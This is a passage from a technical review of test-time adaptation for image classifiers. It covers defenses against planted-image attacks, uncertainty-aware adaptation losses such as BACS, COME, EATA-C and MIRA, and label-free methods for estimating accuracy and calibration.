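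Wu and colleagues also used only stored statistics in the last few layers, where the attack had shifted the batch statistics most. Together, the two changes roughly halved the success rate of an attack with 20 planted images on an ordinary network, with a negligible loss of accuracy. They warn that an opponent with more images could still succeed.

Park and colleagues tested this defense against an opponent who knew about it. On ImageNet-C, the attack on one image succeeded 32.2% of the time, compared with 97.8% without the defense. On a Wide ResNet, however, an attack on all CIFAR-10-C images produced an error of 43.0% with the defense and 37.3% without it. A running average that gave 80% of the weight to earlier statistics did better on ImageNet-C, where the attack on one image succeeded 11.0% of the time, but such an average adjusts more slowly when conditions really change.

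Blending probably also worsens calibration. Recomputing the statistics removed much of the overconfidence that corruption had caused, so returning partway to the stored ones should bring some of it back.

### Filtering by entropy

EATA's filter, which skips high-entropy images, costs nothing on honest CIFAR-10-C data compared with Tent, as EATA's error was 18.0% and Tent's 19.7%.

The filter works against planted images only if the network is uncertain about them. When Su and colleagues added an entropy threshold to a plain entropy-minimizing method, the error under an attack with high-entropy images fell from 73.9% to 35.9%. Under an attack with low-entropy images, which they designed with such filters in mind, it fell only from 54.1% to 46.2%. Nguyen and Nguyen planted images with lower entropy than benign ones, and their attack succeeded on 90.2% of marked CIFAR-10-C images when the network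 used EATA.

Park and colleagues found that planted images made up 20% of each batch before filtering and still at least 15% of what remained afterward. Filtering also happens too late to block the first route, because each image contributes to the batch statistics before the network computes that image's entropy.

### Slow updates and resets

CoTTA resisted the attacks of Su and colleagues partly because it learns from an averaged copy of itself, which no single batch can change much. Su and colleagues added CoTTA's components one at a time to the entropy-minimizing method with a threshold. Training for consistent predictions on altered copies of each image cut the error under the two attacks to 24.0% and 20.1%. Adding the averaged copy cut it further to 20.2% and 19.8%, about the same as Tent's error without an attack.

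Nguyen and Nguyen found a weakness in this defense too. CoTTA limited their attack's success rate to 13.6%, but a simple change to the planted images raised it to 41.4%. They did not design that change specifically to defeat CoTTA, so an attack that was designed to do so might succeed more often.

The closest test of resets used a defense that restored a random 1% of the weights to their source values at each step. Without the other defenses, it lowered the error from 54.1% to 29.7% under one attack and from 73.9% to 50.7% under the other. Adding it to the other defenses brought no further benefit.

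A full reset like RDumb's should erase any damage accumulated through the second route. It can't protect the batch that contains the planted images, because they affect the statistics immediately. It can also come too late, since RDumb resets every 1,000 batches and Cong and colleagues needed only 40 to lower Tent's score in fog by more than 12 points. A reset triggered by concentrated predictions might respond sooner to an attack that causes collapse, but it would probably miss an attack on marked images. An opponent could also trigger such resets to keep the model from adapting.

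Another option is to make the network more robust before deployment by training it on deliberately altered images. Wu and colleagues found that this lowered the attack's success rate by about 80 percentage points with eight planted images per batch, but with 32 the attack still succeeded more than 70% of the time. Cong and colleagues found that such training protected TTT but reduced its ordinary accuracy, and each pass over the data took about 13 times as long.

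A service could avoid most of these problems by keeping a separate adapted copy of the model for each customer, so that different customers' images never share a batch or an update. Each copy would have fewer images to learn from, but this may be acceptable for recomputed statistics, since small, well-mixed batches worked nearly as well as large ones in tests by Guha Majumdar and Saha. However, a single customer's images are less likely to be well mixed. Separate copies also do not help when the opponent can place objects in front of the customer's camera.

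## Adaptation losses that take uncertainty into account

Resets, filters and robust statistics limit the damage from entropy minimization but keep its loss, which is lowest when the model is certain about every image. Some researchers have changed the loss itself. To do so, they need a way to tell, without labels, which predictions deserve confidence. Most compare several versions of a model and put more trust in predictions on which the versions agree.

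### BACS and the clear-label assumption

Zhou and Levine (2021), in *Training on Test Data with Bayesian Adaptation for Covariate Shift*, began by asking what we can learn about a classifier from unlabeled images. In the standard Bayesian account of supervised learning, we can learn nothing, because it models the process that produces images as independent of the rule that assigns labels. Seeing more images therefore doesn't change which parameters are plausible.

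Zhou and Levine add one assumption, that test images mostly have one clear label. People will show a classifier of cars and bicycles a car or a bicycle, and rarely something in between. Parameters that leave the test images ambiguous then become less plausible, and the most plausible parameters θ are those that maximize

log q(θ) − α · (mean entropy of the predictions on the test images).

Here q(θ) is the plausibility of θ given the training data, and α sets the strength of the assumption. The second term gives entropy minimization. The first term, which Tent lacks, keeps the network close to what it learned in training. The method, BACS, doesn't need the training data for this, because it stores q as a normal distribution for each weight, estimated from the values the weight took late in training.

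The assumption is doubtful for severely corrupted images, which can be ambiguous. Zhou and Levine also expect any single network that maximizes this objective to be overconfident. They therefore train ten networks from different random starting points, adapt each one separately and average their probabilities. Averaging lowers confidence when the networks disagree. If seven networks give "paint" a probability of 0.99 and three give "asphalt" 0.99, the average probability of paint is about 0.70.

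The table gives results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, averaged over all corruptions and severities. Each gradient-based method made one pass over the images to adapt and a second to predict.

| Method | Networks | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 1 | 41.8% | 0.064 | 3.13 |
| Recomputed statistics | 1 | 51.5% | 0.171 | 2.68 |
| Tent | 1 | 57.1% | 0.034 | 2.04 |
| BACS without averaging | 1 | 58.1% | 0.043 | 2.04 |
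| Recomputed statistics | 10 | 58.3% | 0.259 | 2.43 |
| Tent | 10 | 62.4% | 0.101 | 1.79 |
| BACS | 10 | 63.0% | 0.083 | 1.73 |

BACS had the best accuracy and NLL, but a single network with Tent had a lower ECE. Averaging predictions across networks probably caused underconfidence. The top probability of an average can't exceed the average of the top probabilities, so averaging never raises mean confidence. Averaging the predictions of ten Tent networks raised accuracy by 5 points, so confidence minus accuracy must have fallen by at least 5 points.

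Averaging raised both the accuracy and the ECE of these networks, which by the same reasoning suggests that recomputing the statistics had already made them underconfident. If so, Tent's entropy-minimization steps improved calibration by raising confidence. In the 2020 Google experiments, however, recomputing the statistics lowered the ECE of a single network on ImageNet-C.

On CIFAR-100-C at severity 5, averaging over ten networks lowered Tent's ECE from 0.228 to 0.059, while BACS had an ECE of 0.065. The improvement in calibration therefore came from the ensemble, not from the term q. Running Tent on a single network for five passes instead of one raised accuracy from 62.5% to 63.5%, but also raised ECE to 0.259.

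The term q lets BACS update all the weights safely in most cases. Without it, adapting the whole network brought accuracy close to zero on many corruptions. But the term can also limit accuracy. When adapting from street numbers to handwritten digits, BACS reached 86.3% accuracy after ten passes with the term and 93.0% without it. Zhou and Levine acknowledge that their simple normal distributions probably describe the plausible weights poorly and can constrain the network too much. The larger practical obstacle is that an operator must train, store and adapt ten networks.

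### COME and belief in "unknown"

Zhang, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *COME*, keep a single network and compute entropy on a different set of quantities. COME also uses the overall size of the scores, which softmax ignores, and treats it as a measure of evidence. It first sets negative scores to zero. For K classes with scores z_k, it then computes

S = Σ exp(z_k),  b_k = (exp(z_k) − 1) / S,  u = K / S.

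The number b_k is the belief in class k, and u is the belief reserved for "unknown". Together they add up to one. COME minimizes the entropy of the whole list:

−Σ b_k log b_k − u log u.

This loss is zero when all the belief is on either a single class or "unknown", so the model no longer has to be certain about a class to minimize it.

In Amin and Kim's two-class example, described earlier, a test image that barely resembled either class had lower softmax entropy than a training image that strongly resembled both. COME's u is 0.57 for the test image and below 0.001 for the training image. It is less clear that u measures evidence in an ordinary network, because standard softmax training doesn't fix the overall level of the scores.

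Pretrained networks usually put much more belief in the top class than in "unknown", so minimizing the new entropy alone would still push most predictions toward certainty. Zhang and colleagues therefore limit how far u may move from its value in the source model. Running the source model alongside the adapted one would take much more computation, so they use an approximation. They write the vector of scores as a direction multiplied by a length (its norm) and treat the length as a constant when computing the gradient. An update can still turn the vector toward one class, but the loss does not directly push its length up.

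The three-class image with scores 2, 1 and 0 shows what a fixed u would do. Here S is 11.1 and u is 0.27. Each class has a probability of at least 1/S, which equals u/K, so confidence cannot exceed

1 − (K − 1) · u / K = 0.82.

Tent passed that level on its second step. The limit proved in *COME* is much looser, at 0.99997 for this image, because the proof uses log S where the definition of u uses S. Neither limit is strict in practice, because updating shared parameters can still change the length of an image's score list.

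COME can replace the entropy loss in existing methods. Zhang and colleagues tested it with a Vision Transformer on ImageNet-C at severity 5. They scored uncertainty by the false positive rate, which is the share of correct predictions flagged as doubtful by a threshold set to catch wrong ones, so lower is better. The figure before each arrow is for the ordinary entropy loss, and the figure after it is for COME.

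| Base method | Accuracy | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tent | 52.8% → 61.2% | 70.1% → 66.5% |
| SAR | 54.2% → 64.2% | 66.7% → 63.8% |
| EATA | 62.1% → 64.5% | 65.1% → 63.8% |
| CoTTA | 46.1% → 49.1% | 67.9% → 67.5% |

About two thirds of COME's gain over Tent came from the snow and frost corruptions, on which Tent failed badly. COME raised accuracy from 10.5% to 58.4% on snow and from 26.4% to 61.3% on frost. It took 130 seconds to process 50,000 images, compared with 129 for Tent.

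The false positive rate measures how well confidence separates right predictions from wrong ones. A model could be 20 points overconfident at every confidence level and still score well on it. Zhang and colleagues reported neither ECE nor NLL, so their results show better ranking and far fewer collapses, but not whether confidence matches accuracy.

The ablation also casts doubt on the role of "unknown". Average accuracy was 52.8% with neither the new entropy nor the constraint on length, 52.7% with the new entropy alone, 60.9% with the constraint alone, and 61.2% with both. The new entropy mattered mainly on the worst corruption, where adding it to the constraint raised accuracy from 25.5% to 51.7%.

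Zhang and colleagues concede that the constraint may work less well when the pretrained model is overconfident. This is a serious limitation for calibration, since most of the networks discussed so far were overconfident on corrupted images before adaptation.

### EATA-C and disagreement with a sub-network

EATA-C, the method proposed in *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, obtains a second prediction from the same network by skipping some of its layers at random. The shortened version is called a sub-network. For each batch, EATA-C takes these steps:

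1. The full network predicts every image. These are the predictions the user receives.
2. EATA's filters choose the images to learn from.
3. A randomly drawn sub-network predicts the chosen images.
4. A consistency loss, KL(p_sub ‖ p_mix), measures how far the sub-network's prediction is from p_mix, a weighted average of the two predictions that leans toward the full network's.
5. A second term is the entropy of the sub-network's prediction, multiplied by +1 if the two versions predict the same class and by −1 if they don't.
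6. One gradient step on the affine parameters lowers the sum of the two terms and EATA's penalty on parameter changes.

The consistency loss moves the sub-network's prediction toward the full network's, even when that lowers confidence. If the full network gives paint a probability of 0.6 and the sub-network gives it 0.8, the loss lowers the sub-network's probability toward 0.6. The term in step 5 then raises confidence where the two versions predict the same class and lowers it where they don't. The two versions share parameters, so the update changes the full network too.

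The table shows results on ImageNet-C at severity 5. EATA, EATA-C and SAR adapted to all 15 corruptions in succession, whereas the researchers reset Tent before each one.

| Method | Accuracy, ResNet-50 | ECE, ResNet-50 | Accuracy, Vision Transformer | ECE, Vision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 17.9% | 0.126 | 39.8% | 0.075 |
| Recomputed statistics | 33.7% | 0.027 | – | – |
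| Tent | 43.1% | 0.085 | 53.9% | 0.088 |
| SAR | 44.0% | 0.103 | 58.2% | 0.093 |
| EATA | 48.4% | 0.143 | 62.6% | 0.146 |
| EATA-C | 49.5% | 0.057 | 66.7% | 0.051 |

EATA-C cut EATA's ECE by 60% on the ResNet and 65% on the transformer while improving accuracy on both. Recomputing statistics gave the ResNet an even lower ECE, but its accuracy was almost 16 points lower.

A separate test on the transformer, with a reset before each corruption, measured the effect of each part. The consistency loss alone gave 65.6% accuracy and an ECE of 0.033. The entropy term alone gave 53.4% and 0.041, about the same accuracy as Tent with less than half its ECE. Together they gave 65.9% and 0.025. The gain in accuracy therefore came from the consistency loss, and the sign change in the entropy term further improved calibration.

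With the penalty on parameter changes in place, adding EATA's filters lowered accuracy from 66.4% to 65.9% and raised calibration error (ECE) from 0.026 to 0.033. But the filters also removed about a third of the backward passes, which compute the gradients. On the ResNet, EATA-C needed about 83,000 forward and 33,000 backward passes for 50,000 images, compared with 50,000 of each for Tent.

The networks in these tests had been trained with random layer skipping, so their sub-networks could already classify images well. In a network trained without it, a disagreement might be due more to the missing layers than to the difficulty of the image. The study used 2,000 images similar to the training data to compute EATA's penalty for ImageNet.

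### MIRA and small changes to the last layer

MIRA, Kim and colleagues' method, changes only the last layer. The earlier layers, which account for most of the computation, process each image once, and MIRA then applies hundreds of slightly altered versions of the last layer to the resulting features.

It measures the disagreement among these copies by mutual information. If p_m is the prediction of copy m, M the number of copies and p̄ their average prediction, then

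MI = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ H(p_m).

The first term is the entropy of the average prediction, and the second is the average entropy of the individual predictions. The difference is zero if all copies give the same probabilities, and it grows as their predictions diverge. It is the same as the disagreement term in TPT's loss, but with altered classifiers in place of altered images.

MIRA attaches to an existing method such as Tent. For each batch, it works as follows:

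1. It draws 300 random changes to the last layer and applies each of them at 16 sizes.
2. At each size, it computes the batch's mean MI and the share of copies that predict the same class as the average. It chooses the smallest size at which MI has risen 3% of the way from its lowest to its highest value and at least 90% of the copies agree. If no size meets both conditions, it uses the MI condition alone.
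3. It draws new copies at the chosen size and gives each image a weight proportional to exp(−MI/0.25) multiplied by the confidence of the average prediction. The weights have a mean of one.
4. It takes a gradient step to lower the weighted sum of H(p̄) and the copies' average entropy. The last layer itself stays fixed, and the base method determines which parameters change.

Suppose a batch contains three patches of road and MIRA uses only two copies. The table gives each copy's probability for paint.

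| Patch | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Average | H(p̄) | Mean entropy of copies | MI | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.673 | 0.673 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.673 | 0.468 | 0.205 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0 | 1.57 |

The average predictions for patches 1 and 2 are identical, so a filter based on their entropy would treat the patches alike. MIRA gives patch 2 less than half the weight of patch 1 because the individual predictions averaged for patch 2 disagree with each other.

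Kim and colleagues added MIRA to four methods, using a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C at severity 5. The number before each arrow is the base method's result without MIRA.

| Base method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 36.6% → 39.5% | 0.048 → 0.036 | 3.25 → 3.02 |
| SAR | 36.7% → 39.3% | 0.036 → 0.029 | 3.25 → 3.05 |
| EATA | 40.0% → 43.2% | 0.055 → 0.053 | 2.98 → 2.75 |
| ROID | 44.9% → 45.4% | 0.076 → 0.038 | 2.65 → 2.59 |

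All three measures improved in every row. ECE hardly changed with EATA because confidence rose by 3.0 points and accuracy by 3.2.

Most of this improvement in calibration came from the altered copies rather than the weights. On a ResNet-34, Tent had 34.2% accuracy and an ECE of 0.064. Minimizing the two entropies over the altered copies, with every image weighted equally, gave 36.4% and 0.044. Adding the weights raised accuracy to 37.0% but did not change ECE. MIRA's prediction is also an average over these copies, which by itself tends to lower confidence, as averaging the ten networks did in BACS.

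The size of the alterations affects calibration much more than accuracy. Kim and colleagues raised the MI threshold from 3% to 10%, which selects larger changes. On CIFAR-100-C, ECE improved from 0.045 to 0.030. On ImageNet-C, it worsened from 0.036 to 0.079 because mean confidence fell to 30.6% while accuracy was still 38.4%. The best threshold depends on the data, and finding it requires labels. The agreement condition offered no protection at the default settings, since no ImageNet-C batch met both conditions.

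On ImageNet-C, MIRA with Tent took 1.8 times as long as the unadapted network and used 3.7 times as much memory, compared with 1.2 and 2.2 times for Tent alone. Changing the last three layers instead of one raised accuracy by only 0.3 points, worsened ECE from 0.046 to 0.065 and took 57 times as long.

In another test, on a stream with changing conditions, MIRA raised accuracy from 37.5% to 40.7% and left ECE at 0.028, but NLL worsened from 2.71 to 2.93. The model must have given the true class very low probabilities more often, which ECE doesn't measure.

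### Certainty distillation

Amin and Kim address overconfidence more directly. Their method makes two copies of the network, a teacher and a student. It softens the teacher's prediction for each image with a temperature that is higher when the prediction has high entropy or the scores are small compared with those of training images. The student learns from the softened predictions, and the method then applies the batch's average temperature to the student's scores.

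On Office-Home, ECE fell from 0.313 to 0.111 for art, from 0.282 to 0.072 for clip art and from 0.194 to 0.060 for product photographs. The temperature is at least 1.2, so the last step always lowers confidence. This helped networks that were badly overconfident. But on the ordinary photographs, where the network was already almost perfectly calibrated, ECE rose from 0.002 to 0.007. Calibration would probably also get worse for a network that was underconfident from the start.

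### Why the published figures don't give a ranking

Results for these methods are hard to compare even when the benchmark has the same name. Two studies tested Tent on a ResNet-50 with ImageNet-C at severity 5, resetting it before each corruption. Kim and colleagues measured 36.6% accuracy and an ECE of 0.048, while *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* reports 43.1% and 0.085. The second study used five times as many images of each corruption, so Tent took many more steps, and its network was trained differently. MIRA's lower ECE is therefore not evidence that it calibrates better than EATA-C.

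The Vision Transformers used to test COME and EATA-C both averaged 39.8% accuracy before adaptation. But on Gaussian noise the first was 35.1% accurate and the second 12.9%, so they were different networks.

Zhang and colleagues also report 58.1% accuracy for EATA with COME and 56.1% for BACS. The BACS figure matches the result for the single-network version in Zhou and Levine's online test. Full BACS, which uses ten networks, reached 61.8%.

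### When all versions share an error

BACS, EATA-C and MIRA all assume that a prediction is more likely to be right when different versions of a model agree on it. Kim and colleagues tested this by comparing batches with similar entropy. Accuracy tended to be lower on batches with high MI than on batches with low MI, although the difference was small at some levels of entropy. MI therefore provides some information about accuracy that entropy does not.

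That comparison pooled different corruptions, so the result may partly come from corruptions that both raise MI and lower accuracy. MIRA's weights, however, have to distinguish images within one batch, and those images usually share a corruption. EATA-C's entropy term is better evidence on this point because it acts on individual images and more than halved Tent's ECE at similar accuracy.

Agreement stops being informative when every version makes the same mistake. If fog gives a patch of asphalt the features of paint, all of MIRA's copies receive those features, and slightly different last layers will all label the patch as paint. Kim and colleagues give the probability that a random change to the last layer puts a rival class ahead of the predicted one:

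Φ(−m / (σs)),

where m is the predicted class's lead over the rival, σs is the standard deviation of the random change in that lead, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the lead is three times that standard deviation, the probability is 0.13%. The true label doesn't appear in the formula. A stable prediction is one that lies far from the boundary between classes, whether or not it lies on the correct side.

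Patch 3 in the example could be such a mistake. Both copies give paint a probability of 0.95, so MI is zero and the patch has the largest weight in the batch. If it is really asphalt, MIRA learns most from the one prediction that is confidently wrong. EATA-C's consistency loss wouldn't reinforce the mistake, because it is zero when the two versions give identical probabilities, but the entropy term would still raise the sub-network's confidence in paint.

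Separately trained networks should share fewer mistakes than copies of one network, but they can still share some because they learn from the same training images and receive the same corrupted images. Even with ten networks, BACS was almost never right on images with the most severe loss of contrast.

Once a model has collapsed, its versions are likely to agree on nearly everything. Kim and colleagues tested Tent on a stream with changing conditions and related images in each batch. Its accuracy was 14.8% and its mean confidence was 0.968. Adding MIRA only raised accuracy to 15.2%, lowered mean confidence to 0.965, and reduced ECE from 0.820 to 0.813. They concede that MIRA cannot fully correct severe errors in the features, and that adapting to an unrepresentative stream may reinforce existing biases.

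COME has a similar weakness, even though it doesn't compare versions, because it depends on the source model's u. If fog leads the source model to give the wrong class a very high score, u is close to zero from the start. With three classes and a u of 0.01, confidence can still reach 0.993, so COME would do little to restrain it on images that the source model gets confidently wrong.

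## Checking an adapted model without labels

None of these losses guarantees that confidence will match accuracy, so an operator still has to check the adapted model. Measuring calibration directly requires correct labels, which aren't available in deployment. Researchers have instead looked for signs of error in the model's own outputs, either image by image or over the whole stream.

### Why a fitted temperature goes out of date

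Fitting a temperature before deployment calibrates one model on one kind of data, but both the model and the data change during adaptation on a stream. Nam and colleagues saw the effect of each change. A fixed network's reliability diagram changed along a stream even though its ECE was near 20% at both ends, and calibration error tripled when Tent updated the network on a single corruption.

Two stretches of data can have the same ECE but need opposite corrections. Suppose a two-class network has a confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 70% on one stretch, then a confidence of 0.7 and an accuracy of 90% on another. Its ECE is 0.2 on both. A temperature of about 2.6 corrects the first stretch, but on the second it lowers confidence to 0.58 and raises ECE to 0.32. The second stretch needs a temperature of about 0.39.

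*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) notes that a temperature tuned on labeled source data often fails under distribution shift for models such as CLIP also. But CLIP's zero-shot prediction can serve as a reference. ZAEC restores the entropy of that prediction, and *Bridging the Confidence Gap* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) chooses a temperature that brings the adapted confidence close to the zero-shot confidence. An ordinary network in fog has no such reference, because its source model is usually badly calibrated in fog too.

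### SICL and changes of style

The method that Nam and colleagues propose, SICL, replaces the network's confidence with a measure of how well each prediction survives small changes to the image's style. Research on style transfer treats the mean and standard deviation of each channel in the early layers as a description of style, such as color and contrast. What remains after standardizing the channel represents the content. For each image, SICL takes these steps:

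1. It computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of every channel in the first layer's features f.
2. It adds random noise to both and rebuilds the features as (σ + δε₂) · (f − μ)/σ + (μ + δε₁). Here ε₁ and ε₂ are standard normal noise, and δ is how much μ varies across the current batch.
3. It repeats this 20 times, runs the rest of the network on each version, and records the share s that keep the original prediction.
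4. It makes other versions that keep μ and σ but add noise to the standardized features, which distorts the content. It records the share c of these that keep the prediction.
5. It reports s · (1 − c) as the confidence.

If 18 of 20 style changes leave the prediction the same and 18 of 20 content changes alter it, the confidence is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

Step 4 is meant to detect collapse. If a ten-class model has collapsed and always predicts the same class, its predictions survive every change of style and every distortion of content. Both s and c are then 1, so the reported confidence is zero. With an accuracy of 10%, the model's ECE is 0.1, whereas it would be about 0.9 if s alone were used as the confidence. The discount also lowers the confidence of models that have not collapsed. A correct prediction that survives half of the content distortions gets a confidence of at most 0.5.

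SICL takes no gradient steps and doesn't change the predicted classes. It needs many extra passes through every layer after the first, although five style variants were enough to keep ECE below 0.10 on CIFAR-100-C.

#### Comparison with other corrections

Nam and colleagues tested SICL with five adaptation methods on two ResNets and with two methods on a Vision Transformer. They compared it with a fixed temperature and three other corrections: dropout, TransCal and PseudoCal. Dropout averages predictions made with random parts of the network switched off. TransCal fits a temperature to source images, weighted to resemble the test images, and PseudoCal fits one to artificial blends of images. The table gives average ECE on streams with a single corruption and streams where the corruption kept changing.

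| Benchmark and stream | Fixed temperature | Dropout | TransCal | PseudoCal | SICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, single | 0.219 | 0.138 | 0.448 | 0.139 | 0.077 |
| CIFAR-10-C, changing | 0.183 | 0.159 | 0.481 | 0.154 | 0.071 |
| CIFAR-100-C, single | 0.138 | 0.128 | 0.226 | 0.135 | 0.068 |
| CIFAR-100-C, changing | 0.444 | 0.124 | 0.373 | 0.195 | 0.055 |
| ImageNet-C, single | 0.174 | 0.167 | 0.196 | 0.148 | 0.107 |
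| ImageNet-C, changing | 0.154 | 0.149 | 0.186 | 0.109 | 0.084 |

SICL's ECE averaged 13 percentage points lower than that of the other corrections, but TransCal's poor results inflate that figure. On CIFAR-10-C, TransCal's ECE was often around 0.57 for networks that were 77% accurate, which only severe underconfidence can produce. Averaged over the rows of the table, SICL's ECE was about 14 points lower than with a fixed temperature, but only about 7 points lower than with dropout or PseudoCal.

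The fixed temperature did worst on the changing CIFAR-100-C stream, where EATA on a ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 43.7% and an ECE of 0.553. If the network was overconfident at every confidence level, ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy, so its average confidence was about 99%.

The comparison omits the ECE of the adapted networks with no correction, so it doesn't show whether the fixed temperature improved calibration. Ten of the twelve fixed-temperature results on ImageNet-C are identical for the two streams, which is unlikely for different data, so those two rows deserve less weight. Nam and colleagues also chose settings for all the corrections using labelled images with Gaussian noise, one of the test corruptions, and an operator wouldn't have those labels.

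Computing ECE within each batch and then averaging over batches keeps errors from cancelling out, as they can when predictions are pooled over a stream. However, chance differences within a small batch raise the figure, so even a perfectly calibrated model would not score zero.

#### Where style and content overlap

SICL assumes that an image's style is independent of its content and that only content determines the label. Two experiments support this separation on these benchmarks. Averaging predictions over versions of an image with distorted content gave more than four times the calibration error of averaging over versions with altered style. Taking style statistics from the last ResNet block, which encodes more content, also gave much higher errors than taking them from earlier blocks.

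The assumption fails when two classes differ mainly in style. In the road example, the mean brightness of a patch separates paint from asphalt. Changing that brightness can make one look like the other, so SICL would give low confidence to correct answers. Conversely, if a network mistakes a wolf for a dog because of its shape, its prediction may stay the same through every change of color and contrast, and SICL would give high confidence to a wrong answer.

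Nam and colleagues also used SICL to choose which images a network learns from. They tested this with SoTTA, an adaptation method for noisy streams, on a CIFAR-10-C stream mixed with handwritten digits. Filtering by SICL's confidence instead of the network's own raised accuracy from 75.4% to 76.4%.

### Counting changed predictions

An operator can measure mean confidence on an unlabeled stream, but needs an estimate of accuracy to calculate the overall gap between the two. The simplest estimate is mean confidence itself, but this assumes the gap is zero. When Press and colleagues tested this estimate with a ResNet-50 on 23 datasets, it was wrong by 26.0 points on average.

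Their own estimate, weighted flips, makes use of the way entropy minimization tightens clusters. If a network already separates the classes well, tightening the clusters should change few of its predictions. They record the network's predictions for 1,000 images, adapt it for 1,000 steps with RDumb, and add up the changed predictions:

WF = Σ flip_i · c_i,

where flip_i is 1 if the prediction for image i changed and 0 otherwise, and c_i is the image's rank by initial confidence, from 0 to 1. A prediction that was confident and then changed therefore counts most. A fitted curve converts the total into accuracy:

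accuracy in percent = 0.00036 · WF² − 0.32 · WF + 75.66.

If 200 predictions change and their average rank is 0.5, WF is 100 and the estimate is 47.3%. The method adds only 20 forward passes to the 1,000 adaptation steps.

Weighted flips had an average error of 5.75 points, compared with 8.17 for the best earlier method, COT, which measures how far the network's outputs have moved from those on ordinary images. COT was more accurate on ImageNet-C (2.23 points against 4.79). The largest errors for weighted flips were on ImageNet-A (21.61 points) and NINCO (18.07), which contains objects from outside ImageNet's classes. Both results make sense if the network's predictions are wrong but stable, because the method doesn't count mistakes that never change.

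Fitting the curve requires labeled images, here ordinary ImageNet images and a few extra corruptions. The same curve worked for other networks without refitting, and five of the eight that Press and colleagues tried had lower errors than the original ResNet-50. The larger limitation for calibration is that the method estimates the accuracy of the network before adaptation, so subtracting that estimate from the adapted network's confidence would compare one model's confidence with another's accuracy.

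### Disagreement under dropout

AETTA (Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues, 2024) estimates the adapted model's accuracy on each batch without labels or source data. It runs the model ten times with dropout and measures how often the resulting predictions disagree with the full model's.

The rate at which copies of the model disagree can equal their error rate under two assumptions. The copies must behave like separately trained networks, and the share of copies that choose a class, h_k, must equal the probability that this class is correct. Two copies then disagree with probability 1 − Σ h_k², and any single copy is wrong with the same probability. If 70% of copies predict paint and 30% predict asphalt, both probabilities are 0.42. AETTA therefore needs a form of calibration to estimate accuracy.

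Collapse breaks the second assumption, because the copies then agree on wrong answers. Lee and colleagues therefore scale up the disagreement when predictions concentrate on a few classes:

estimated error = disagreement · (E_avg / E_max)⁻³,

where E_avg is the entropy of the average prediction over the batch and the copies, and E_max is its largest possible value. Suppose the copies disagree on 5% of images. If the predictions cover all classes evenly, the estimated error is 5%. If E_avg is 40% of its maximum, the estimate rises to 78%. But if the copies never disagree, the estimate is zero however concentrated the predictions are.

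The scaling also inflates the error estimate under label shift, even when the model has not failed. On a stream that contains 50 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes in equal numbers, a good model's E_avg is about 57% of the maximum. AETTA then multiplies the disagreement by 5.5, so a disagreement of 10% becomes an estimated error of 55%.

Lee and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 with six adaptation methods at severity 5, in batches of 64. The table gives the average difference between estimated and actual batch accuracy, in percentage points. Mean confidence here includes temperature scaling, so its column also measures miscalibration.

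| Benchmark and stream | Mean confidence | AETTA | AETTA's worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, single corruption | 6.4 | 5.1 | 6.8 (CoTTA) |
| CIFAR-100-C, single corruption | 25.4 | 8.6 | 20.2 (EATA) |
| ImageNet-C, single corruption | 21.7 | 9.6 | 17.4 (SoTTA) |
| CIFAR-10-C, changing | 15.3 | 6.0 | 9.1 (Tent) |
| CIFAR-100-C, changing | 40.7 | 5.7 | 6.7 (SAR) |
| ImageNet-C, changing | 19.7 | 9.2 | 19.2 (SoTTA) |

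AETTA was especially useful when adaptation failed. With Tent on the changing CIFAR-100-C stream, mean confidence differed from the true accuracy by 58 points, while AETTA's estimate differed by 6. Some of AETTA's error is probably unavoidable, because accuracy varies by chance from batch to batch. If a model's long-run accuracy is 50%, its accuracy on a batch of 64 differs from that by about 5 points on average.

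#### Resets driven by estimated accuracy

Lee and colleagues also used AETTA to decide when to return to the source model. Their rule resets the model if the last five accuracy estimates are lower than the five before them, or if an estimate falls below a fixed level such as 20%. This raised accuracy by an average of 11.7 points across the six methods. Resetting at every change of corruption, which requires knowing when the changes happen, raised it by only 8.7 points.

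The rule helped some methods and hurt others, which the average does not show. It raised Tent by 36.8 points and EATA by 48.6, both of which had been failing, but lowered SAR, RoTTA and SoTTA by between 5 and 6 points each. The first condition makes no allowance for chance, so ordinary variation between batches may have triggered needless resets.

### Agreement between adapted models

Accuracy can also be estimated by comparing several networks. *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (Kim, Sun and colleagues, 2023) builds on an earlier finding. If we plot each network's accuracy on shifted images against its accuracy on ordinary ones, and rescale both axes with the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, Φ⁻¹, the points often lie close to a straight line. The rates at which pairs of networks agree often follow nearly the same line. Measuring agreement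 needs no labels, so an operator can fit the line to agreement rates and use it to convert a network's known accuracy on ordinary images into an estimate for shifted ones. For example, if the line has a slope of 0.75 and passes through the origin, 94% accuracy on ordinary images gives an estimate of about 88% on shifted ones.

Without adaptation, the pattern does not hold for some shifts. Networks that were 92–95% accurate on ordinary images scored anywhere from 10% to 50% on shifted ones. After adaptation with Tent, the line fitted CIFAR-10-C images with Gaussian noise almost perfectly, and the average error of the estimates fell from 11.99 points to 2.34.

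A simple model suggests why. Suppose two classes have normally distributed features with means μ and −μ and covariance Σ. A linear classifier with weights θ then has an accuracy of

Φ(θᵀμ / √(θᵀΣθ)).

If the shift only multiplies the means by α and the standard deviations by γ, the quantity in brackets is multiplied by α/γ for every classifier, and all the points lie on one line. If the shift changes the direction of the means or the shape of the covariance, the effect varies between classifiers. In the last layer's input, the cosine similarity between class means on clean and noisy images was 0.69 before adaptation and 0.99 after Tent. Recomputing the batch statistics alone also gave 0.99, so Tent's gradient steps added almost nothing to this alignment.

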